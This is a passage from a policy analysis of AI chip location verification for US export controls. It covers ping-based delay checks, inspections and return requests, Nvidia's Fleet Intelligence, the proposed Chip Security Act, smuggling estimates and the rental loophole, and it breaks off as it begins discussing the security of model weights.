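2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code that no other chip holds, and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and compares the signature with its record of that chip.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

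The number is random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signature shows that this particular chip replied, rather than another machine closer to the server. Advanced AI chips already carry keys for proving their identity (a process called attestation), so the method needs new firmware, the chip's built-in software, but no new hardware. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100 chip.

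The signal travels out and back, so for a round-trip time *t* and a signal speed *v*,

distance ≤ v × t / 2.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. The southern tip of the Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and the mainland is farther, so the chip cannot be in mainland China.

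Fibre is not the fastest possible medium, however. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, and at that speed a reply within 10 milliseconds could come from 1,500 km away. The conclusion about Singapore still holds, but the margin is smaller. The same arithmetic gives rough limits for other cities:

| Landmark city | Distance to Hainan or the Chinese mainland | Slowest reply that rules out China, at fibre speed | Slowest reply that rules out China, at the speed of light in a vacuum |
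|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Bangkok | 800 km | 8 ms | 5 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms |

### Why delay can prove that a chip is near but not that it is far

Officials can use a timed reply to set a maximum distance to a chip. Grunewald explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that they "can rule out that the chip is further away". They cannot rule out that it is closer, because a reply can be slow for many reasons. A chip in Singapore might take 60 milliseconds to answer because the network is congested or the cable takes a detour, and a chip in Shenzhen might take 60 milliseconds too.

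The method can therefore help honest owners show where their chips are, but it cannot prove that a chip was smuggled. Many supporters present it this way. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended that chip designers add a feature, meant to work in software alone, that lets owners prove a chip is not in China (CNAS 2025). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise treats a location report as evidence owners can offer, which would make it easier for them to show that they comply. The regulator still has to decide what to do about chips that respond slowly or not at all.

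Repeating the check reduces false alarms, because one fast reply is enough for a chip to pass. Suppose that temporary congestion makes one ping in five too slow. If a regulator pinged 100,000 honestly placed chips once each, about 20,000 would look suspicious. If each chip had five independent tries, only about 32 would fail every time.

Repeating the measurement does not help much near a border, because the delays that matter there are permanent. A data centre in Hanoi would have to answer a local landmark within 1.4 milliseconds to prove that it is not in China. That limit includes the time needed to compute the chip's signature and pass the message through other equipment, plus any detour in the cable. If these add two milliseconds to every reply, the test can only show that a chip next door to the landmark is within 200 km of it, and part of China lies within that radius. Placing more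 landmarks near the border, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest for high-risk areas, would shorten the cables but not the processing time. An honest owner in such a place might need an inspector's visit to prove the chip's location.

Elsewhere, several landmarks can work together. Each reply defines a circle around one landmark, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) reports that a working service used delay to locate internet addresses to within 100 km across much of the area it covered. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives a more optimistic best case for chips, about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond, so that accuracy leaves very little room for unexplained delay.

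Location verification is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two data centres in the same city. GPS would be more precise, but according to Transformer, its signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The low precision also benefits customers, because they reveal only a chip's rough location and nothing about the data it is processing.

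### What the method has to trust

People who study the method disagree about how hard it is to deceive. Dorsey, a former analyst at the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that an attacker can add delay to a signal but never remove it. In Dorsey's view, any interference therefore widens the area where the chip could be and makes its location more suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald think a determined owner may also be able to make replies arrive sooner.

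Part of the disagreement comes from how the system sets its time limits. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore accepts only replies that arrive within 13 milliseconds, a chip in Hainan cannot answer in time. If the server accepts 20 milliseconds, on the assumption that every signal travels through ordinary fibre, a chip in Hainan could pass by using a faster link. Stricter limits are safer but exclude more honest owners. Bangkok is about 1,400 km from Singapore, and a reply from there takes at least 14 milliseconds through fibre, so Thai data centres would need their own landmark under the strict limit.

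Older systems for locating computers by network delay give reason for caution. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) notes that most of these methods proved easier to evade than their developers claimed. Some attackers could fake a position to within a few tens of kilometres of the place they wanted. The systems often relied on ordinary pings, which do not protect the timing measurements from manipulation. Signed replies to random numbers partly fix this.

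The method also depends on the chip's private key staying inside the chip. The calculation limits how far away the holder of the key can be, so if someone extracts the key, the result may no longer apply to the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue, and they think chips probably need better protection against tampering before countries could rely on the method to check on each other. They are concerned about well-resourced governments, which are harder to stop than a company that resells chips for profit.

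In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel test a possible remedy. They propose recognising each GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip most AI developers use) by measurable characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of the chips in small tests. It would have to do nearly as well on hundreds of thousands of chips, because even a 1% error rate would produce thousands of false alarms.

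The landmark servers must also be trustworthy. If an adversary took control of one, its measurements would be worthless, so the system adds a new target that its operator must protect. The added risk is limited, because a compromised landmark could hide the diversion of chips but would not by itself give anyone control over the chips or the models that run on them.

### Inspections, paperwork and returned chips

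Avellar and Grunewald compare delay-based verification with five other ways of checking where chips are, all of which they think governments or companies could introduce within about a year. They rate each method on its effectiveness and on how much access it requires to a company's premises and data. A high effectiveness rating means the method is hard to evade for state-linked buyers, companies that buy through intermediaries, and brokers who exist mainly to supply forbidden customers. A medium rating means a sophisticated actor could evade it, and a low rating means an adversary with moderate resources could do so alone. The ratings reflect the researchers' judgement rather than tests.

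CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) judged most of the same methods by its own four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Only two methods met all four.

| Method | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Access required (Avellar and Grunewald) | Meets all four criteria (CSET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Low | Not invasive | Not listed as a category |
| On-site inspections | High | Invasive | Yes |
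| Remote inspections by fixed camera | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only | No |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| Delay-based verification | High | Not invasive | Yes |

Document checks trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the data centre using contracts, shipping records and warehouse logs. They are cheap, and software could do much of the reading. But chips often pass through distributors and many small resellers, and documents can be false. Avellar and Grunewald consider the checks most useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to forbidden customers.

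In an on-site inspection, BIS officials or accredited auditors visit a data centre, count the chips and compare serial numbers with their records. The records are a weak point because BIS knows how many chips a company has received in total, but most companies don't have to log what they currently hold. Inspectors can also be deceived. A 2026 indictment alleges that three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, used replica servers to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works and, in the strongest version of the check, to verify a running chip's identity using its key.

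Inspecting by video reduces travel costs. Fixed cameras can monitor server rooms continuously, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material, or employees can carry a camera through the building while an auditor directs them. The main worry is that AI can now generate convincing fake video in real time. Auditors can make the video harder to fake by giving unpredictable instructions.

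Random return requests replace the visit with a parcel. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline is supposed to show that the chips were already in the country. A fairly small sample would reveal a large diversion. If a fraction f of an owner's chips is missing and BIS asks for n of them, the chance that it asks for at least one missing chip is

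1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a company with 10,000 chips has diverted a tenth of them, 22 requests give a 90% chance of naming at least one that it no longer has. The burden on an honest company would be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips would already be replacing about 45 a year.

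The calculation assumes that an owner cannot substitute another chip for the missing one, and the two groups of researchers may disagree on this point. CSET calls such schemes mail-in inspections and finds them insufficiently secure. Avellar and Grunewald rate them highly effective but acknowledge that embassy staff would need training to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. Because the staff would also need secure storage and a central register of chips, they propose starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. CSET's caution seems justified until someone tests the intake procedures.

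Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another method, in which systems constantly check whether the machines around them are still present. These checks show that the machines are together but not where they are. They would reveal that a single server had left its data centre, but might not detect that somebody had moved the whole group.

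No method in the table works well if inspectors look only where owners invite them. Avellar and Grunewald draw this lesson from Iraq, where the IAEA concentrated on inspecting particular facilities in the 1980s and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. They recommend combining frequent delay checks, occasional video sessions, and on-site inspections for risky exports or suspicious results.

Their high rating for delay-based verification seems generous for state-linked buyers, given the unresolved questions about keys and landmarks. The rating is easier to defend for brokers and shell companies, which have less money and expertise for evasion. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a method can be useful even if it can be evaded, because it deters people by making smuggling more expensive.

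### CSET's proposal for a central system

CSET favours ping-based verification with physical inspections as a follow-up, partly because of cost. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET study's three authors, described the cost comparison in an interview with Tavenner (2026) for *Should We Track AI Chips?* The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. An inspector has to travel to each site, but a landmark server can check many more chips at little extra cost.

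The result is strong evidence about which method is cheaper, if the range of assumptions was realistic. It does not show that pings can replace inspectors, because when a chip doesn't answer a ping, someone still has to find out whether it is in China, in storage or broken.

CSET describes the total cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". In its 2024 proposal, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on the same work, put the costs at full scale at less than $1 million for developing firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. On these estimates, the technology itself seems cheap. Even the highest annual figure equals the value of roughly 330 chips at $37,500 each, the average in a smuggling case mentioned by AI Frontiers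 in which about 8,000 chips were worth $300 million. Investigators' salaries and customers' compliance costs would be additional.

How the system is organised matters as much as the technology. CSET recommends that BIS first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, so that industry can develop and test solutions. After a trial period, BIS could require the best approach or continue to let companies choose. One body should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be and reporting when it is somewhere else, even after the chip has changed owners several times. Otherwise the duty to report could pass to the latest buyer, who might be the smuggler.

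CSET also wants a trusted third party, certified by BIS, to run the servers that ping the chips and collect the results. This would avoid a conflict of interest, because a chip designer earns money from sales that its own system might expose as suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald propose instead that chip makers set up the landmark servers and that exporters or end users start the checks when BIS asks for them. Their arrangement would probably be quicker, since the chip makers control the firmware, but CSET's would give a sceptical regulator more reason to believe the evidence.

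The CSET researchers support location verification with reservations. They expect it to generate investigative leads and raise smugglers' costs, but write that it has significant shortcomings to which policymakers have paid too little attention. According to Voltgrid News, it cannot distinguish neighbouring data centres or show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia can pass every check while a Chinese company rents it. If verification made smuggling harder, some Chinese buyers might rent more chips instead, and counting the chips kept out of China would then overstate the gain for the American lead.

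Verification also has gaps when chips cannot respond to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method starts to work only when a chip is installed and connected, so it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage until a chip fails to appear where it should. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory verification, suggests periodic on-site audits for data centres that are deliberately cut off from the internet for security. Feldgoise also told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

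Some critics have rejected the idea more completely. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argued that chip tracking was not yet viable and could do more harm than good. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could implement chip tracking, but Nvidia has not confirmed this (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). The H100 prototype makes "infeasible" hard to defend, but "untested" is still fair for a system that has to work at scale against dishonest owners.

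### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that does part of the work of location verification. Fleet Intelligence is a free service that data centre operators use to monitor their own Nvidia chips. The operator installs a small program on each server. The program reads the chips' power use, temperature, workload, memory traffic and errors, as well as the condition of the connections between them, and sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service. The operator can then use a dashboard to spot overheating, failing parts and idle capacity.

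The agent can read data but cannot change anything on the server. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, the company described it as optional and said its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that Nvidia could not use the software to switch off smuggled chips it discovered in China.

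Fleet Intelligence also checks that chips are genuine. The agent collects measurements of a chip's configuration once a day, or whenever the operator asks, and the chip signs them with a key that Nvidia can recognise. Nvidia's servers compare the measurements with reference values and return a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but not where the chip is. According to Nvidia, this attestation works on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but cannot attest it.

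EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service relies on server data and communication delays for location. Nvidia's technical introduction to Fleet Intelligence explains the health and integrity checks in some detail but does not explain how the delay check works or how accurate it is. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones" by the physical or cloud location in which they are enrolled.

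This kind of monitoring tool relies on the operator wanting accurate information. Nvidia's *User Interface Guide* explains that the service shows the machines on which the operator has installed the agent and enrolled the chips. Suppose a company buys 1,000 chips, enrols 900 and sells the other 100 to a buyer in China. Its dashboard would accurately show 900 healthy chips. To discover the missing 100, someone would have to compare the dashboard with an independent list of all the chips the company had received.

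For the proof to hold against a dishonest owner, the owner must also face consequences when a chip does not report. Until recently, operators could decline to install the software. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The service covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has not said what share of its chips that is or what will happen to operators that refuse. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, and checking the chips there against a complete list of serial numbers could reveal the 100 missing chips even if the software never did.

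## The Chip Security Act and the budget for export enforcement

Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds is a condition of doing business with Nvidia, which can drop it. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, would make location checks a legal condition of exporting a chip. The checks would cost the government little, and most of the public money would go to the BIS staff who act on the results. How far the checks and enforcement would extend the American lead depends on how much of China's computing power comes from smuggled chips.

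### How many chips smugglers move

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling to China comes from the June 2025 CNAS report that also recommended location checks. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At $37,500 a chip, the average in the smuggling case AI Frontiers described, 140,000 chips would be worth about $5 billion.

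Any such estimate has a wide range because smugglers hide what they sell. One method scales up from the chips that investigators have found, but the result depends on an unknown detection rate. The 8,000 chips in the AI Frontiers case would imply a total of 40,000 smuggled chips if they were a fifth of the total, or 400,000 if they were a fiftieth. Another method takes shipments to countries such as Malaysia and subtracts the chips in known data centres there, but it counts every chip in a warehouse or an unlisted data centre as smuggled.

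Who receives the smuggled chips may matter more than the total number. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act, cites a February Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China. If the report is right, a modest number of chips at a leading developer could affect the American lead more than a much larger number spread across small firms.

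Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to the CAIS Action Fund. In December 2026 he told senators that some of the company's chips had ended up in China despite the restrictions, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The debate is now mainly about how much smuggling there is and what would reduce it.

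The indictment of the three men affiliated with Super Micro illustrates why counting is difficult even on site. If the allegation about replica servers is true, an inspector who counted boxes and read labels would have found nothing missing. Checking every chip's key would probably have exposed the fraud, but someone would still have had to find the real servers.

### What an alert is worth without investigators

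BIS has few people to check on foreign buyers in person. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Its budget that year was about $191 million. The administration asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

A smuggler's chance of facing an investigation is roughly

p = d × i,

where d is the chance that BIS notices the diversion and i is the chance that it has someone to follow up. Suppose that both are 10%. The smuggler then faces a 1% risk. Doubling the number of investigators alone would raise this to 2%, and tracking that raised d to 90% would bring it to 9%. Doing both would bring it to 18%. The figures are invented, but they show why the two kinds of spending belong together. Each additional investigator achieves more when there are good leads, and a lead that nobody follows up deters no one.

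False alarms add to the work. Suppose BIS tracks a million exported chips and smugglers have taken 1% of them. In a given month, 1% of the rest fail to respond because they are broken, in storage or badly connected. BIS would receive about 20,000 alerts, half of them about honest owners. Data centres hold many chips each, so the alerts might involve only 200 sites. One officer visiting two sites a week would need almost two years to check one month's alerts. Phone calls and company records would resolve many cases sooner, but that also takes staff.

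Neither the 2025 bill nor the version its sponsor offered in June 2026 provides money for enforcement. The Act is part of the annual defence policy bill, while BIS gets its budget through a separate spending bill. Congress could therefore order BIS to write and enforce new rules without funding the enforcement. Techkoll mentions fears that lawmakers will tie the defence bill to a stopgap budget at the end of the year. Stopgap budgets usually hold agencies near their previous spending, so BIS would have new duties but few new staff.

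### What the Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan and seven other lawmakers from both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House of Representatives in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). In June 2026 Huizenga offered a longer version as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the House's draft of the defence bill. The later version gives industry more time and the Commerce Department more discretion.

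| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Advanced chips, and computers containing them, in listed export categories | Similar categories, but only products designed or marketed for data centres |
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What the exporter must have | A mechanism that verifies the chip's location | A mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern |
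| Duty to report diversion | Mandatory for licence holders with credible information | Optional: the final rule "may include" one |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must impose those it finds appropriate | Commerce may impose them |
| Kill switches | No limit | No instruction to require them |
| Waiver | None | Available under strict conditions |

The main export categories are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. The amendment excludes gaming hardware, ordinary processors, chips that route network traffic, and every chip inside the United States. Countries of concern are those under an American arms embargo, which include China, and any others the department names.

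The amendment lists several ways an exporter could meet its main requirement, including regular on-site audits, signed statements from an American-controlled operator that all its chips are accounted for, and pings from a trusted landmark server. Commerce could also vary the mechanisms it demands by region or company. An American cloud provider in Norway might only have to sign statements, while a new reseller in Malaysia might have to accept both pings and audits. This flexibility suits the technology, since delay-based checks can prove much more in Singapore than in Hanoi, but it also allows a lenient department to accept statements almost everywhere.

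The 2025 bill would have required licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. A company that never looked would have had little to report. The amendment lets Commerce decide whether to include a reporting duty in its final rule. The duty would apply when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, once the owner has had reasonable time to check or repair it. That trigger suits ping-based verification better, because a missing or slow reply is the only sign of trouble the method gives. The new duty could be stricter than the original, but if Commerce leaves it out, BIS would have to rely on its own checks.

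Both texts let Commerce keep a record of covered chips abroad, listing each chip's location and current user. This may be the most useful power in the Act, because it would give BIS an independent count to compare with what owners report. The amendment also requires anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or guards the chips, not just licence holders, to supply information for the record, so a chip could change hands several times without BIS losing track of it. However, keeping the record is optional and would require staff.

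The 2025 bill set a fairly clear path to more intrusive technology. Commerce had to study additional mechanisms within a year, including ways to verify what kind of work a chip is doing and to change how an illegally acquired chip functions. It then had two years to require the mechanisms it judged appropriate. The amendment postpones the first study to two years after enactment, drops both methods from the list of things to examine, and leaves any further requirement to the department's discretion.

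In the amendment's June wording, nothing "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch (which would let someone disable a chip remotely), a geofence (which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area) or any change to hardware. The clause does not forbid companies to build such features, and it leaves the department's other powers over exports intact. This is weaker than the ban on kill switches that supporters often describe. It is also weaker than an earlier description of the bill: CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process.

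If the president signed the defence bill at the end of December 2026 with the June deadlines unchanged, Commerce would owe Congress a report by late July 2027, draft rules by late September and a final rule by the end of the year. That is a long wait for a measure meant to protect a lead of four to eight months. The original bill's 180-day deadline would have fallen in June 2027, although a rule written that quickly would probably have contained more mistakes. By July 2025, House drafters had extended the deadline to one year in a marked-up *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025).

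### The Act's status in December 2026

The Act reached the defence bill along with two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act would push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. By July 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three, and the Senate's managers planned to include them in the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

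Interest grew in November after reports of an affair between Huang and a former executive of a company called Megaspeed, whom US officials have accused of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed.

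A senior House Republican released the negotiated text of the defence bill, more than 4,000 pages long, on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it that week. The bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in the article, said it would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. McGuire said that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. They may also have changed details of the Chip Security Act since June.

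The bill was not yet law on 9 December, when it was due before the House Rules Committee, with final votes in both chambers to follow. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal notes, so the tracking requirement has a much better chance of passing than it would have had as a separate bill.

### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association's claim that chip tracking is "potentially infeasible" is hard to reconcile with Representative Bill Foster's account of private talks with Nvidia. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the company's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing.

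Foster has an interest in the answer, so the anecdote alone is weak evidence. But Foster has designed computer chips, and independent experts agreed in May 2025 that the technology was readily available, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia itself as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The objection also applies only to pings. A company can let an auditor into a data centre, which could be enough under the June text.

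Trade associations argue more narrowly that the technology needs validation at a global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the industry is opposing the deployment that would provide this validation. Since the amendment allows different mechanisms in different places, Commerce could start with pings in a few countries with favourable geography and rely on audits elsewhere. The industry would then learn how often chips that have not been diverted fail a check before the rule covered everyone.

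### Whether tracking creates new security holes

Any new function in a chip's firmware gives attackers something else to study. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that included a way for the authorities to listen in. Officials had said the chip was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it. Only one commercial phone ever used it.

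The comparison with the Clipper chip is strongest for features that give an outsider control. A kill switch in every exported Nvidia chip would be a very valuable target for attackers, because anyone who broke into it could shut down data centres in dozens of allied countries. A location check exposes much less, since it does not give access to the customer's data the way Clipper was meant to give access to phone calls.

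A badly written update could still introduce a flaw, and a mandate would spread it to many machines. The June amendment says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. But its detailed study of new vulnerabilities is not due until two years after enactment, a year after the first mechanisms become compulsory. Making the study due earlier would be an inexpensive improvement.

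Stricter requirements that Congress might add later are the more serious worry. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster's original plan included preventing chips from starting up without a proper export licence. According to Newsroom America, Foster now intends to introduce stricter legislation in 2027 requiring advanced chips to have a verified licence before they could connect. This would stop smuggled chips from working, which location checks cannot do, but it would also create the single point of failure that opponents of the current Act fear.

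### Lost trust and the push towards Huawei

Foreign customers may prefer hardware that does not report to a company or government abroad. China's government made this argument before any tracking rule existed. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, but in the following weeks Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

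This episode is evidence of a reaction, though it is hard to say how much of the reaction was caused by tracking. Chinese officials already wanted companies to use domestic chips, and the American debate gave them a public reason. The effect on the lead also depends on the period considered. A Chinese company that turns down an American chip it could legally have bought usually has less computing power that year, but its order then helps Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, pay for better products. Unlike most of Congress, Huang argues, according to Techkoll, that China should have access to older generations of chips so that it remains dependent on American technology.

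Supporters reply that Huawei cannot yet offer an equivalent. FDD Action quotes McGuire as saying that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. McGuire favours strict controls, and the 2027 figure is a forecast. Buyers who want the most powerful chips would still lose a lot of performance if they switched to Huawei to avoid a location check. Those who only need to run existing models have more reason to switch, especially if Huawei's prices are low.

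The record of chips may damage goodwill in third countries more than the pings, because it would give BIS a list of who uses every covered chip in, say, Indonesia. The amendment requires Commerce to determine how its rules would apply in countries that restrict data exports. It also requires yearly assessments of foreign competitors' chips and allows a waiver if the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and if the department's other powers have not dealt with the problem of foreign chips. Commerce would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days before using the waiver.

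Congress also offers customers something in return. In the 2025 bill, it expressed the hope that better security would allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries, and in the amendment it asks Commerce to recommend where it could relax the controls. Relaxing them would ease the complaint about trust, but if regulators approve larger exports because they believe in a check that smugglers can evade, more chips could reach China than before.

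### Nvidia moves before Congress does

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement on 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. It had earlier tried a milder approach in Southeast Asia, where cloud companies reportedly had to join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The new rule applies everywhere outside the United States, and its results are meant for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

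The company also said it would appoint a chief compliance officer from outside and create a team for national security and intelligence. Martin reports that it will apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to its servers worldwide. The department wrote those rules with Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore in mind.

These steps weaken the claim that tracking is impractical, since Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has made a form of it compulsory for some customers. But they do not make the Act redundant, because Nvidia's requirement leaves out other companies' chips and foreign buyers that are not neoclouds, such as universities, manufacturers and the resellers through which chips often disappear. Nvidia also loses revenue if it cuts off a customer who fails a check, whereas violating the Act would carry the penalties of export control law.

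### Kimi K3 and the chips that are where they should be

A location check can work perfectly and still miss the most important case of 2026. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips rented through a cloud in Thailand. If that is right, BIS would have received no alert even with every measure described so far in force. A landmark server in Bangkok would have received prompt, correctly signed replies, an auditor would have found every serial number in its rack, and Fleet Intelligence would have shown busy, healthy chips at an approved site.

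The relevant facts in such a case are who is renting the chips and how they are using them. The record of chips might list the Thai cloud company as the user without naming its tenants. A method for verifying a chip's workload could in principle have revealed a very large training run, but the June amendment dropped that method, among others, from the Commerce Department's list. Rules on remote access address the problem more directly by making the cloud company responsible for knowing its customers. Commerce's own rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025* (2026), and the defence bill would write a licence requirement into law. Enforcing either one again requires investigators to examine shell companies and rental contracts.

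Tracking therefore affects only one of the main ways in which Chinese developers obtain computing power:

| Source of computing power | Would location tracking reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Chips smuggled after the rule takes effect | Yes, if BIS follows up missing chips |
| Chips smuggled earlier | Hardly, since they are already in China |
| Chips sold to China under licence, such as the H200 | No, because they are allowed to be there |
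| Chips rented in other countries | No, because they stay where they are allowed to be |
| Chips made in China, or made abroad for Chinese front companies | No, because they are not American exports |

Nobody knows precisely how large each source is, but the earlier formula for a lead built on compute can be used to compare different estimates. If effective compute grows 25-fold a year, removing a fraction x of the rival's computing power adds 12 × ln(1 / (1 − x)) / ln 25 months to the lead. In the table, x is the smuggled share of that computing power multiplied by the fraction of smuggling that tracking stops, minus the share that Chinese companies replace by renting.

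| Smuggled share of China's computing power | Tracking stops half, and renting replaces half of that | Tracking stops half | Tracking stops all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 months | 0.2 months | 0.4 months |
| 25% | 0.2 months | 0.5 months | 1.1 months |
| 40% | 0.4 months | 0.8 months | 1.9 months |

The likely gain is weeks, and less than two months even under very favourable assumptions. The formula divides computing power evenly among developers, so the gain could be larger if smuggled chips go mainly to the best ones, as the report about DeepSeek suggests. Because this time would come from slowing the rival, it would be more useful for safety than time gained by speeding up.

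If China's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, as the world's new capacity has, about 60% of the stock at any moment is less than a year old. A tracking rule that began at the end of 2027 would therefore have most of its effect by the end of 2028. In the meantime, renting access to chips is the quickest way for Chinese companies to make up for the ones they can't get, so the value of tracking depends heavily on whether the US government enforces the remote-access rules at the same time.

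## Protecting model weights from theft

Chinese developers smuggle and rent chips because training a strong model takes so many of them, but running a finished model takes far fewer. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Whoever copies the weights gets the benefit of all the computing power, data and research that went into them. A rival eight months behind would catch up on the day of the theft, and if it stole an unreleased model, it might have one better than any public American model.

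Copied ideas help a competitor more slowly than stolen weights do. Epoch AI notes that a developer that learned overnight how to reproduce a competitor's new method would still need a training run of perhaps three months, during which the leader would keep making progress.

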